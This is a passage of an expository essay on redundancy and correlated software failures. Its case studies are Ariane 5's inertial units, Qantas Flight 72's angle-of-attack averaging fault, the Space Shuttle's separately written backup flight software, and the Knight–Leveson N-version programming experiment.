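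ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* lists 14 measures. Several concern testing, including complete simulations with as much real equipment as possible and trajectory data in the specifications. Others deal directly with the shutdown:

- Switch off the alignment function immediately after lift-off, and run no software in flight unless it is needed.
- Do not allow any sensor to stop sending its best available data.
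- Where feasible, confine an exception to the task that caused it, and devise backup capabilities.
- Reconsider which components are critical, taking software failures into account.

The third measure would have saved Flight 501, because only the useless alignment task would have stopped. None of the 14 measures requires different software in the second unit. But the inquiry board concluded that a backup policy must allow for software failures, and that engineers should assume software is faulty until the best accepted methods show it is correct.

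### Qantas Flight 72

On 7 October 2008 an Airbus A330 was flying from Singapore to Perth with 303 passengers and 12 crew. It was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when the nose suddenly dropped. The captain pulled back on the sidestick at once, but the aircraft did not respond for about two seconds. It lost 690 feet before returning to its assigned height. Within three minutes the nose dropped again, less steeply.

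The first drop threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt against the ceiling. At least 110 passengers and nine crew members were injured, twelve of them seriously, and another 39 people received hospital treatment. The crew diverted to Learmonth, the nearest suitable airport.

*In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) report on Qantas Flight 72, explains that the A330 is a fly-by-wire aircraft, in which computers move most of the control surfaces by electrical signals. Three air data units of the same design supplied these computers with airspeed, altitude and other measurements, including the *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so the computers are programmed to push the nose down before that happens.

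Two minutes before the first drop, air data unit 1 began sending spikes (brief, wrong values) without marking them as invalid. Its processor had probably attached the label of one measurement to the value of another. Investigators never found the trigger, but they suspected a rare event combined with a slight hardware weakness in a few units. The same failure had occurred only three times in 128 million hours of operation, twice in this unit.

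Identical spares are well suited to a fault like the one on Qantas Flight 72, which affected one unit and left the other two working normally throughout the flight. When the flight control computers pushed the nose down, they had correct data from units 2 and 3.

### How a second spike got through

For most measurements, the flight control computers used the median of the three values. If two units gave 2.3 and the third gave 50.6, the median would be 2.3 and the spike would have no effect.

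Airbus could not safely use this method for the angle of attack because sensor 1 was on the left side of the fuselage, while sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. In some conditions, such as when the aircraft was slipping sideways, the two right-hand sensors could be wrong in the same way and outvote the correct one on the left. Airbus therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and added safeguards against a bad value from either.

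The computers compared all three values 25 times a second. If one value differed too much from the median for more than a second, they rejected the air data from the unit that supplied it for the rest of the flight. To prevent harm in the meantime, they switched from the current values to the last valid result for 1.2 seconds as soon as value 1 or 2 differed too much from the median. They also limited how fast the result could change in normal operation.

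The computers were vulnerable when the hold ended, because they then took one new average of values 1 and 2 without comparing it with value 3 or limiting the change. This was harmless unless a second spike was present at that moment, in which case the computers accepted it. For bad data to get through, each spike also had to last less than a second, since a longer one would have led the computers to reject the unit.

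Airbus reconstructed the first drop in a simulation, with these values:

| Moment | Value 1 | Value 2 | Value the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | normal | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| During the 1.2-second hold | spike, then normal | 2.3° | 2.3° (held) |
| As the hold ended | 50.6° (second spike) | 2.3° | about 26° |
| After the second spike | normal | 2.3° | falling gradually to normal |

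The limit on the rate of change, meant to suppress sudden errors, now slowed the return to the correct value. Two automatic protections responded to the false angle. One moved the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, by 4 degrees and the other by 6, for a total of 10 degrees nose-down. For about 1.8 seconds, the captain's sidestick had no effect on the aircraft's pitch.

Averaging also prevented another check from catching the bad value. If the angle in use fell outside the range from −10 to +30 degrees, the computers switched to a simpler set of control rules that lacked the 4-degree protection. The spike was well outside this range, but its average with a correct value was inside it.

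### What the monitor channel compared

The A330 has three "primary" flight control computers, one of which acts as the master and calculates the orders for the control surfaces. The other two monitor it and can take over. Two "secondary" computers, with different hardware and software, can also move some of the surfaces.

Each of the five computers contains a *command channel* and a *monitor channel*, with separate processors, memories, power supplies and input and output circuits. The command channel calculates the orders and drives the control surfaces. The monitor channel performs the same calculations and compares the results, and also compares each surface's actual position with its calculated position. If a difference exceeds a threshold for a set time, the computer stops controlling that surface or, if the difference is in the master's orders, stops all its work. The computer next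 in line then takes over.

This monitor channel is therefore much closer to a copy than to a specialist monitor. According to the ATSB, separate teams wrote the software for the two channels to reduce the risk of a shared coding error. The channels' clocks were also deliberately unsynchronised, so that the channels sampled the air data at slightly different times. But both teams worked from the same specification, which included the rule for the 1.2-second hold, and software that implemented this rule correctly would accept the second spike.

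Airbus had also written its functional requirements in a formal graphical language so that programmers would make fewer mistakes when turning them into code. However, this also makes a mistake in the requirements more likely to reach both channels unchanged.

During the first drop, the monitor channel raised a fault only because the two channels reached the end of the hold at slightly different moments and briefly calculated different elevator positions. As a result, primary computer 1 lost control of the elevators. Primary computer 3 became the master but soon shut down in the same way, and primary computer 2 took over. The takeovers worked as designed, but computer 2 used the same rule for the hold, and it was the master when the second drop began.

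More faults followed, and one of the secondary computers took over the elevators. Its different software gave no protection against a false angle of attack, because the computer carried out orders that a primary computer had calculated. During the second drop, the faults switched the system to the simpler control rules, which lacked the 4-degree protection. The ATSB considers that this left little potential for more drops as severe as the first.

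### Where the rule came from, and how Airbus changed it

Airbus had added the hold to correct a problem. It had first used the angle-of-attack program from its earlier A320, which had no hold. On a test flight in December 1991, sensors 2 and 3 were both temporarily wrong, and the computers rejected the correct value from sensor 1. Airbus then redesigned the program. It chose 1.2 seconds as the longest the aircraft could rely on an old value while manoeuvring, and it required a fresh value at the end so that one hold could not lead straight into another. Each of these decisions was reasonable, but together they created a moment when the computers would accept a bad value.

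Airbus's safety assessment had listed the possible result, a nose-down command that the crew could not counteract, but the only cause it identified was two air data units sending wrong angles at the same time. Airbus had considered runaway values and spikes from a single unit and concluded that the program could handle them. It knew that spikes occurred but had seen very few on any one flight.

The ATSB found no similar event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and its sister model, the A340. One event gives a rate of less than 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour. The certification guidance allowed a rate between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for a failure of this severity, so the aircraft met the requirement. Airbus had set a stricter target of less than 10⁻⁹. The observed rate is about 36 times that limit, although a rate based on a single event is very uncertain. Spikes alone were not enough to cause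 an accident. In September 2006, the same air data unit had set off false stall warnings on the same aircraft for 30 minutes, with no reported effect on its flight path.

The ATSB names several features that, with hindsight, could have prevented the accident or reduced its effect, including limits on the range and rate of change of each value and a comparison between the angle of attack and the aircraft's pitch. The comparison would have been the kind of plausibility check that a specialist monitor makes. In steady, level flight the two angles are about equal, so an angle of attack of 26 degrees with the nose only slightly raised would mean that the aircraft was descending steeply. The altitude readings from the two healthy units showed that it was not. But the ATSB points out that designers also have to avoid needless complexity and add such features only when they have identified a need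 for them.

Airbus first changed the crew procedures, telling pilots eight days after the accident to switch off the air data from a unit that showed the associated warning. When the failure occurred on another Qantas A330 that December, the crew switched off the air data after 28 seconds and the nose did not drop. The ATSB's notice on the safety issue (2011) describes the new software, which no longer contained the 1.2-second hold. The software still averaged values 1 and 2, but it checked the consistency of all three in additional ways and rejected a unit whose angle-of-attack values oscillated. By the end of 2011, the European regulator had certified it for all but one of the A330 and A340 models.

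### Silence and agreement

On Ariane 5 the fault was easy to detect, and both units reported it. But both also shut down, so neither could take over. The best remedy for such a fault is to limit how much shuts down. A unit that abandons one task and continues the rest may be more useful than a second unit that shuts down completely.

On Flight 72 the computers continued to work and accepted the same false angle of attack. The correct value from unit 3 was available throughout, but the computers, as specified, did not use it when it was needed. If the two channels had been perfectly synchronised, comparing them would have found no difference. A more capable backup would not have helped, because the comparison did not show that a backup was needed. To catch this sort of fault, a monitor has to use information that the shared calculation leaves out, or apply a different rule to the same information.

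The two kinds of fault can also occur together. After Ariane's units stopped, the main computer treated their diagnostic output as valid data and issued a wrong command. Shutting down is safe only if the receiving computer can tell that the unit has stopped.

The false command on Flight 72 was brief, and a human pilot was there to recover from it. The captain had already begun using the standby instruments and the first officer's display because his own readings were fluctuating. In that sense he was a monitor with other sources of information, which Flight 501 lacked, although the computers overrode him for the first two seconds.

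### What identical copies do well

Neither accident shows that identical copies are a poor choice in general. Suppose, hypothetically, a unit fails from a hardware fault on one flight in 10,000, and a design fault disables every copy on one flight in a million. If hardware faults are independent, the chance of losing all *n* units on a flight is roughly *h*ⁿ + *d*, where *h* is the hardware fault rate and *d* is the design fault rate.

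| Identical units | Chance of losing all of them on a flight |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 101 in a million |
| 2 | about 1.01 in a million |
| 3 | about 1.00 in a million |

The second unit makes total loss 100 times less likely, but the third barely reduces the risk further because 99% of what remains already comes from the design fault. An engineer with these figures should install the second unit, then spend money on the design before buying a third.

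Identical copies are also the easiest units to compare. If two processors run the same program on exactly the same inputs in the same order, their results should match to the last bit, and the comparator can treat any difference as a fault. Separately written programs rarely match this closely, even when both are correct. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 and 0.2 first and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first and then 0.1 gives 0.6. The comparator therefore needs a tolerance, which involves a trade-off between false alarms and missed errors.

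Exact copies should therefore produce few spurious disagreements, provided that their inputs are the same. The A330's designers deliberately gave up this advantage by giving the channels separate software and unsynchronised clocks. These differences offered some protection against coding errors and timing faults, but they required thresholds and waiting times, and on Flight 72 the channels made the same mistake at different times.

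An identical backup can also take over the whole job, which a specialist monitor cannot. Ariane's standby unit could have guided the rocket for the entire flight if a gyroscope in the active unit had broken.

Finally, the engineers have only one program to verify, so they can concentrate their reviews and tests on it and make each correction only once. They also gain service experience with it faster. Airbus had built about 930 A330s and A340s by October 2008, and one accident led to a correction for the whole fleet. Two different programs would each have needed their own tests, and an error in either could have caused false alarms or a bad takeover.

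The argument is strongest when the money saved goes into finding design faults. Ariane 5 had only one inertial program to verify, but the project did not test it with the new rocket's trajectory. That test would have exposed the fault and cost far less than a second program. A second program might also have helped, since another team might have protected the conversion or used a larger integer. But it might equally have followed the same specification and shut down after some other exception.

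Separate programming did not help on Flight 72 because the mistake was in the specification given to both teams. Designers can keep their identical units and add a backup with different code, as NASA did with the Space Shuttle's fifth computer, but the backup would also need a different rule for handling the data to protect against a mistake like this one.

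## The Space Shuttle's fifth computer and its separately written software

NASA's Space Shuttle carried five identical general-purpose computers. During ascent and re-entry, four of them ran the same program and flew the vehicle together, while the fifth ran a program written by a different company. The pilots' controls had no mechanical link to the engines or control surfaces, so if all five computers had failed, the crew would have lost the vehicle.

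The four copies protected against hardware failures. NASA wanted the Shuttle to remain operational after one failure and safe after a second. Voting takes three computers, so the Shuttle needed four to keep voting after losing one (Garman, 1981, *The "Bug" Heard 'Round the World*). *Computers in Spaceflight* (Tomayko, 1988), a history written for NASA, cites projections for fly-by-wire aircraft that failures would destroy an aircraft three times in a million flights with three computers, and four times in a billion with four.

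That gain depends on the computers failing separately, but a design fault in the shared program could have stopped all four at once. NASA at first accepted this risk and gave the fifth computer only housekeeping work. Then a panel reviewed the plans for the Approach and Landing Tests, in which the Shuttle would glide down from the back of a Boeing 747. Chevers reports in *Shuttle Avionics Software Development Trials, Tribulations, and Successes* that the panel thought flying without a backup was needlessly risky. The scheme for keeping the four computers in step was complicated, and the pilots lacked the direct manual control that Apollo crews had.

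In *Flight Software Fault Tolerance via the Backup Flight System*, Humphrey and Price describe three ways to reduce the risk. NASA could add more checks to the primary software, but it believed the designers were already doing everything practical. It could pay for a second complete version, but that would cost too much and duplicate functions that nobody needed in an emergency. NASA chose the third option, a smaller program for ascent and descent, written by programmers who were partly isolated from those working on the primary software.

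### What differed and what was shared

| | Four primary computers | Backup computer |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | IBM, Houston | Rockwell, California, with two other firms |
| Operating system | IBM's | Rockwell's |
| Scheduling | By priority, with interruptions | Fixed time slots |
| Functions | The whole mission | Ascent, descent and limited control in orbit |
| Requirements | NASA's specifications | A subset of the same specifications |
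| Language and compiler | HAL/S | HAL/S |
| Hardware | IBM AP-101 | IBM AP-101 |

The difference in scheduling caused the most trouble. IBM's operating system always ran the most important task first, interrupting the others. If the processor was overloaded, it delayed or skipped minor work. Rockwell's gave each task a fixed share of time in every cycle, which is easier to verify but copes less well with overload. Tomayko says that Rockwell had argued from 1973 to 1975 for time slots in the primary too. It lost that argument but used them in the backup.

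The two programs were less independent than their being written by separate companies might suggest. Rockwell had also written the detailed requirements from which IBM coded the primary. The Draper Laboratory, which programmed the backup's guidance, navigation and control, had earlier proposed how to synchronise the primary computers. Intermetrics wrote the HAL/S compiler and part of the backup. According to the National Research Council's *An Assessment of Space Shuttle Flight Software Development Processes* (1993), Intermetrics later carried out the independent verification of both programs.

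Accounts of the backup's requirements differ. Jenkins says in *Advanced Vehicle Automation and Computers Aboard the Shuttle* that the backup had its own requirements, while Garman says that both programs used the same specifications. IBM's Tony Macina, interviewed by Spector and Gifford in *The Space Shuttle Primary Computer System*, describes the backup's requirements as a subset of the primary's. The most likely explanation is that Rockwell wrote a separate document but drew its contents from the common specifications. A mistake in the common specifications could therefore have reached both programs, as the rule for the 1.2-second hold reached both channels of the A330's computers.

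The compiler could also have caused common-mode failures. In June 1983, days before the seventh Shuttle flight, an IBM employee discovered a bug in the compiler's latest release. Programmers had already used that release to recompile more than 200 flight modules, and they had to check every one before launch. Tomayko does not report any effect on the backup.

The testers also made the programs less independent by reusing the primary's test data for the backup wherever they could, to save money. In one test case the two programs gave very similar results, and both were wrong. Chevers says that the error would not have had a major effect on the flight, but it led the backup's team to do some independent analysis. When the programs shared requirements and test data, their agreement was weak evidence that they were correct.

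### Passive listening

To get a reading from one of the Shuttle's sensors, a computer had to send a request over a data bus, and an interface unit near the sensor replied. NASA's *Data Processing* describes a "listen mode", in which a computer switches on only its receiver for a bus and picks up the replies to another computer's requests. The primary computers used this mode to share readings with each other, and the backup used it to get all its data.

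The fifth computer was a hot standby that calculated its own guidance and steering commands from the data it picked up. In Macina's words, "it's flying the vehicle, except that all of its commands are disregarded."

The backup depended on the primary to fetch the data because only one computer could safely make requests on a bus. An interface unit halted if it received overlapping messages, so a backup that made its own requests could have cut off the primary's data. NASA's *Space Shuttle Avionics System* states the governing rule that a backup must in no way degrade the primary's reliability or performance. For the same reason, the designers did not let any software-generated data pass from the backup to the primary.

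The primary also had to send the backup data on which requests it was about to make and which cycle it was in. A faulty primary might send bad data, so the backup voted among the versions from the four computers and then checked that the result was reasonable. It also had a time window for each group of requests. If it detected an unexpected request on a bus, it stopped listening to that bus, in case the primary was corrupting the data.

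This protection had a drawback, because the backup needed fresh data to take over. Without fresh data, it could only extrapolate from old readings and stayed ready for just a short time. NASA therefore trained astronauts to decide quickly.

Only the crew could switch control to the backup. An early proposal from Draper had included automatic switching, but NASA dropped the idea because a software fault might trigger it prematurely. Instead, the commander and the pilot each had a button on their hand controller. Under their procedures, they were to press it if they lost control of the vehicle, if several primary computers failed one after another, or if the four primary computers split two against two. Separate hardware then gave the backup control of the buses. The backup restarted its software, read the current state of the vehicle's systems so that its first commands would not jolt them,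 and repeated any critical sequence, such as dropping the boosters, that the primary had not properly performed.

Once the crew had pressed the button, they could not switch back during ascent or descent. The one-way flow of data helps explain why. Engaging the backup cut the primary off from the buses, and the backup sent it nothing, so the primary's record of the flight would soon have been out of date. The crew would also have been returning to software that had just failed. NASA planned for them to reload the primary software and return to it if they reached a stable orbit, where they would have time to do so.

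Pressing the button too early would therefore have been a serious mistake, because the crew would have exchanged four computers that could outvote a faulty member for one with no hardware spare. Garman says the normal advice when in doubt was to stay with the primary.

The two scheduling methods made doubtful cases likely. The backup needed requests to arrive at predictable times, but IBM's system moved tasks around as the workload changed. IBM therefore tied almost all of the primary's repeating tasks to a common cycle counter, which made their timing predictable, though it could still shift under enough strain. Such shifts were normal for the primary and usually harmless, but they could make the backup stop listening. The backup was most likely to raise a false alarm and lose its data when the primary was under strain and the crew might need to replace it.

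### The launch delay of 10 April 1981

The first Shuttle was due to lift off on 10 April 1981. About 20 minutes before the scheduled time, the launch team turned on the backup, and it failed to synchronise with the primary. NASA called off the launch.

Everyone at first suspected the backup, because it would not start properly and the primary had been running for almost 30 hours without apparent trouble. No one considered that the primary might be at fault until about an hour later, when IBM's engineers examined the contents of the primary computers' memories.

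The mistake was in how the first primary computer to be switched on worked out the time. During normal running, the four computers could not each read a clock, because tiny differences between the clocks might lead one to fire a rocket a cycle before another. Instead, they used the first entry in the *timer queue*, the list of times at which tasks were due to start. That entry was the same in every computer and only slightly ahead of the true time. The first computer to start was allowed to read its clock if its queue was empty, which it should have been because the computer had no tasks yet.

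Garman's account gives this sequence:

1. About two years before the flight, programmers added a common routine for preparing the data buses to the start-up code. It contained a short delay, which placed an entry in the queue. Nobody noticed that the queue was no longer empty.
2. About a year later, they lengthened the delay slightly to avoid overloading the processor at another stage of the mission. The entry now lay far enough in the future to cause an error in 1 start-up out of 67.
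3. Some 30 hours before the planned launch, the first computer started and treated this entry as the current time. The start time it had calculated for its repeating tasks therefore seemed to be in the past.
4. The operating system moved the start to the next cycle, as it did with any time in the past. From then on, nearly every task in the primary computers ran one cycle late. Jenkins gives the offset as 40 milliseconds.
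5. One of the few tasks that IBM had not tied to the cycle counter fetched commands sent up from Mission Control. It ran on time, which was one cycle earlier than the other tasks implied.
6. The backup took its timing from the primary's cycle counter, so it was late too. It treated the punctual requests as errors and stopped listening to two of the four groups of buses that served the flight sensors and controls.

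Comparing the four primary computers could not have revealed the fault, because they all followed the timing set by the first one and agreed perfectly. An identical fifth computer would have done the same. The backup detected the inconsistency because it applied a rule that the primary software did not have. However, it blocked the requests that were on time and accepted the late ones, so its check, like a comparison between two units, showed that something was wrong but not what.

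On a favourable reading, the monitor worked as intended, because it exposed a real design fault that had survived thousands of hours of testing and 30 hours of operation. The same fault had apparently appeared in a laboratory about four months earlier, but nobody traced it. It was also less of a fluke than the odds suggest. If it had stayed in the software for all 135 Shuttle missions, with one start-up each, the chance of it occurring at least once would have been about 87%.

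On the other reading, the backup stopped a launch over a fault that was harmless in itself and mattered mainly because there was a backup. The late start put the primary out of step with the telemetry system, but NASA wanted them in step only to make the data easier to analyse after the flight. The early requests affected only the backup, which needed predictable timing. IBM had reworked the primary's scheduling late in development to meet that need, but the rework left out a few tasks. The fault could not have appeared for the first time in flight either, because the computers kept whatever timing they had at start-up. Garman calls the problem "otherwise benign" in the 2006 talk *STS-1 Failure to Sync*. Chevers adds that the mission could have flown successfully with the fault, since the backup would have bypassed the misplaced data and corrected itself if the crew had engaged it.

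Both readings are right about the facts, but the second relies on an analysis, completed several days later, showing that the flight would have been safe. With 20 minutes left, the launch team knew only that its protection against a software failure was not working. It did not know why, and a postponement was a minor setback compared with a software failure in flight. Engineers restarted the computers that night, which cleared the problem, and the Shuttle flew on 12 April. An IBM analyst worked out the role of the timer queue about eight hours after lift-off.

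### Whether the backup would have worked

No crew ever engaged the backup in flight. The National Research Council's *Statistical Software Engineering* (1996) reports this from the flight log up to that time, and Mullane (2015), in *Shuttle Astronaut Mike Mullane Amazing Flight Software People*, confirms it for all 135 missions, through the last landing in July 2011. Mullane, who flew on three of them, recalls that a colleague called the switch the "I'm dying button".

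NASA never tested the backup on an orbital flight. It planned to engage the backup in orbit and fire the manoeuvring engines, but cancelled the test in 1982, partly because the schedule was full and partly because confidence in the system was high. The nearest thing to such a test was in 1977, when an F-8 research jet used the backup's software on eight flights of practice landing approaches.

No crew switched to the backup needlessly in 135 missions, which has some value because crews could not switch back. This record is much weaker evidence of how badly the Shuttle needed a backup. Even if every mission had carried a 1 in 45 risk of a primary software failure serious enough to require the backup, there would still have been about a 5% chance of no such failure in all 135.

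Better evidence comes from a simulator session on 30 September 1981. The crew of the second flight was practising an emergency landing in Spain after the loss of all three main engines when all four primary computers locked up. The crew engaged the backup after 10 seconds, and it took over successfully.

Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, traces the lock-up to a routine that managed propellant for the control jets. The third engine had failed about one second after the second engine, which restarted the routine before it had finished. A variable then held an invalid value, the processors jumped into unrelated code, and the operating system entered an endless loop. Because the computers were identical and had identical data, they all did the same. The error had been in the software during the first flight, and it caused the kind of failure that NASA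 had a second program written to handle.

Orr, who worked on the primary software, also judges for other dangerous errors whether the backup would have saved the crew. Counting the 14 case summaries that concern mistakes in the primary's own behaviour gives this result:

| Result of engaging the backup | Errors |
|---|---|
| Successful | 6 |
| Successful only if the crew acted in time or the vehicle was still recoverable | 5 |
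| Unsuccessful | 3 |

Half of these errors never reached a launch attempt, and most needed a rare combination of events, so the counts are not a success rate. In all three unsuccessful cases, the primary would have left control jets without propellant. In one of them, it could also have lost the jets by firing them with their supply shut off. Even a backup with perfect software could not then have steered the vehicle. The backup also did not check whether the primary was flying well, so in the conditional cases a person had to notice the trouble, in one case within four seconds.

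### What the second program cost

The backup was small at first, with about 12,000 words of code for the landing tests, half of them for flight control. Its first purpose was to hold the vehicle steady long enough for the crew to bail out. The combined Rockwell and NASA team had fewer than 50 people. They could often run five or six simulated tests in an hour, and Chevers says one could call it "the ideal program".

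For orbital flight, the backup had to navigate as well as steer, because some emergency plans took the Shuttle once around the Earth before landing. It grew to almost 100,000 words, about a quarter of the size of the primary, and lost much of the simplicity that had been the main argument for trusting it. Three firms wrote separate parts that depended on each other's timing, without a proper development facility. Chevers writes that for the first six months of comparison tests, the engineers sometimes could not tell whether two sets of results came from the same program. Sixty engineers were still working on the backup in 1983.

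The connection between the programs also needed maintenance and could fail on its own. In March 1983, engineers preparing a simulator found that a new version of the primary software sent the backup four guidance values in the wrong order before launch. The primary would have flown correctly, but the backup's guidance would have gone wrong as soon as the crew engaged it during ascent. The error never reached a flight, but it would not have occurred if the Shuttle had carried only one program.

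NASA had planned to remove the backup after the test flights. According to Humphrey and Price, it kept the backup because it expected hidden errors to remain in the primary software. Error reports had risen and fallen with the number of changes to that software, and when changes became rare, the reports declined gradually instead of stopping. NASA also expected to keep changing the software for years.

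Garman was not convinced that the backup made the Shuttle safer. In 1981 he wrote that people in the project still argued over whether the Shuttle's net reliability was any higher than if the primary had matured alone, though almost everyone on the primary side felt more comfortable with the backup in place. He told Tomayko that adding the backup had probably done the system as a whole more harm than good. He said that the primary's developers were under less pressure once their program was no longer solely responsible for the crew's survival, and that fitting the two scheduling methods together had forced compromises on the primary.

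The launch delay supports the point about compromises, although Garman also says that the new scheduling at first made the primary more efficient. The idea that the developers relaxed has less support. Jenkins cites an analysis made after the 1986 Challenger accident. It found only 0.11 hidden errors per thousand lines of code in the primary, compared with 10 to 12 in typical critical software, though nobody knows what the primary's rate would have been without a backup.

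The possible benefit was limited in any case, because fatal software errors during ascent made up only about 2% of the estimated risk of losing the crew and vehicle. Orr quotes NASA's later estimates of that total risk, which were 1 in 12 for the first flight and 1 in 90 for mission STS-133, near the end of the programme. The estimates for a fatal software error during ascent were 1 in 600 and 1 in 4,400.

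## The Knight–Leveson experiment on separately written programs

The Shuttle's two programs cannot show how often separate groups of programmers make the same mistakes. Measuring that requires many programs for the same task and enough test cases to reveal rare failures. John Knight, at the University of Virginia, and Nancy Leveson, at the University of California, Irvine, published such an experiment in 1986.

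Knight and Leveson were examining *N-version programming*, in which N teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The system runs every version on the same inputs, and a voter takes the majority's answer. Liming Chen and Algirdas Avižienis proposed the method in the late 1970s. It was appealing because independent failures would rarely coincide. If each version fails on one input in 1,000 and the failures are independent, two versions fail together on one input in a million, and a vote among three goes wrong on about three in a million.

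Supporters expected large savings. Engineers could run two versions on a huge number of test cases and treat matching outputs as correct, without working out the right answers themselves. Each version could also be less reliable than a single program would need to be. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* cites a suggestion that companies could buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. The method was already in use. Airbus used two programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310, and Swedish State Railways used two to control signals around Gothenburg. The signals turned red if the programs disagreed.

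### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

The task came from an aerospace company and concerned an imaginary missile-defence system. The program received up to 100 points representing radar echoes and had to decide whether to launch an interceptor. It tested 15 geometric conditions, such as whether a set of points fit inside a circle of a given radius, and combined the results according to rules supplied with the data. It output 241 true-or-false values, the last of which was the launch decision.

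Twenty-seven students, nine at Virginia and 18 at Irvine, each wrote a version in Pascal. Knight and Leveson told them not to discuss the work and answered their questions by email. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification to remove ambiguities that an earlier experiment exposed. They also gave every student the same function for comparing decimal numbers to limited precision, so that harmless differences in rounding would not look like failures.

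Each program then had to pass 200 randomly generated test cases. Knight and Leveson generated a different set for each program, because a common set might have filtered the same faults out of all of them. Finally, they ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs. A real system that encountered an unusual radar event every ten minutes would take about 20 years to encounter a million of them. They compared the results with those of a separate "gold" program, which had already been through several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 values was wrong.

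The programs were individually reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. The worst failed on 9,656 inputs, just under 1%. But 1,255 inputs caused at least two programs to fail, and two of those inputs caused eight to fail.

Some coincidences would occur even if the failures were independent, so Knight and Leveson calculated how many to expect. If program *i* fails with probability *p*ᵢ, the chance that none fails on a given input is the product of all the (1 − *p*ᵢ). They subtracted this and the chance that exactly one fails from 1, which left the chance that at least two fail. Multiplying that by the million inputs gives the expected number of coincidences, which is 127 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). The observed number was about ten times as high. It was 100.5 standard deviations above the expected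 number, far more than the 2.33 needed to reject independence at the 99% level.

One Virginia program failed 323 times, and one of the Irvine programs failed on all of those inputs. If the two had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one. Another Virginia program failed 71 times, and two Irvine programs failed on the same 71 inputs, so a voter comparing those three would have had no correct answer to choose on those inputs.

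The published counts also show what an average pair or trio of programs would have achieved:

| Arrangement | Average failures per million inputs | Expected if failures were independent |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both failing | 13 | 0.4 |
| Majority vote among three | 37 | 1.1 |

Voting among three programs made failures about 19 times rarer, but they would have been more than 600 times rarer if the programs had failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, add that these figures are averages. Some trios were considerably less reliable than some single programs, so a builder who commissions three versions may get less than the average improvement.

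### The mistakes they shared

Knight and Leveson found 45 faults in the programs. In their preliminary analysis, about half involved two or more programs.

The unshared faults were mostly slips. One programmer forgot to set a function's result on one path through the code, so the function returned whatever was in memory. Another typed the wrong array index, which caused 1,297 failures in the million tests but none in the first 200.

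Shared faults tended to be misunderstandings. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but the cosine barely changes near 0 and 180 degrees, so rounding can make different angles look equal. More than one programmer tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also makes a straight line. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another because the surrounding calculations differed. Still, every input that made the second program fail also made the first one fail.

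Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers shared faults because some parts of a problem are hard for everyone, or because compilers and tests catch individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. In either case, the faults that survive testing would be the ones that programmers are most likely to share. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused any of the shared faults. A common education did not explain them either, since every shared fault they had analysed appeared at both universities.

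### The dispute with Avižienis

Avižienis and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph, disputed the experiment for several years. Knight and Leveson answered them around 1990 in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

Much of the criticism concerned method. Avižienis regarded N-version programming as a rigorous process with rules for isolating the teams and documenting their communication. He called the students' work a "casual programming process" and conjectured that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before acceptance. Joseph considered 200 acceptance tests far too few for life-critical software. Knight and Leveson replied that they had followed the method as Avižienis had published it, that the students had tested their programs before the acceptance test, and that the programs failed on only 0.07% of inputs. The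 figure was 27% in an earlier experiment by Kelly, though they conceded that Kelly might have chosen difficult inputs on purpose.

The critics also pointed to a later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), in which teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. The teams removed 82 faults before acceptance, and only one pair of faults was identical. Avižienis and Lyu presented this as different from the Knight–Leveson result. Knight and Leveson objected that the UCLA experiment counted faults, whereas a voter compares outputs. Different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of two programs, could still make both fail on the same input. No one had tested the UCLA programs for independent failures. Their specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed the algorithms, leaving the teams less room to differ.

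Joseph also questioned how Knight and Leveson counted failures. They had counted a three-version system as failing whenever two versions were wrong, even if the wrong answers differed and the voter could detect a problem. They replied that a system that produces no result has also failed. This is true of a rocket in flight, but Joseph has the better case for the Gothenburg signals, where a disagreement turned the lights red and only identical wrong answers could get through. The figures in the table are therefore an upper limit on the failures a comparator would miss in a system that can stop safely.

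The evidence favours Knight and Leveson on independence. A NASA-led group that included Kelly later tested 20 programs from four universities and also rejected the assumption that such programs fail independently. The critics' other claim, that a stricter process would leave fewer shared faults, remained untested, though Knight and Leveson cite one result against it. Timothy Shimeall and Leveson studied eight programs and found that extensive testing was unlikely to catch the faults that caused correlated failures, perhaps because people who devise tests have the same blind spots as people who write code.

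Knight and Leveson concluded only that engineers could not predict the reliability of N-version programming by multiplying the versions' failure rates. They did not say that the technique was useless, though many readers assumed a broader conclusion.

### Why separate teams fail together

Two NASA researchers had already shown mathematically that programs should be expected to fail together even when their programmers never influence each other. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) treat each new version as a random draw from the population of programs that people might write for a specification. They define θ(*x*) as the chance that a randomly drawn version fails on input *x*. A high value means that the input is hard for programmers in general.

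The result takes four steps:

1. Fix an input *x*. Two versions drawn independently both fail on it with probability θ(*x*) × θ(*x*), or θ(*x*)².
2. In service the inputs vary, so the chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over all inputs, weighted by how often each occurs. This is E[θ²].
3. The average failure rate of a single version is E[θ]. Multiplying two such rates, as if failures were independent, gives (E[θ])².
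4. The variance of θ is, by definition, E[θ²] − (E[θ])². The chance of a joint failure is therefore (E[θ])² + Var(θ).

A variance can't be negative, so the joint failure rate is never lower than it would be if the programs failed independently. The two rates are equal only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

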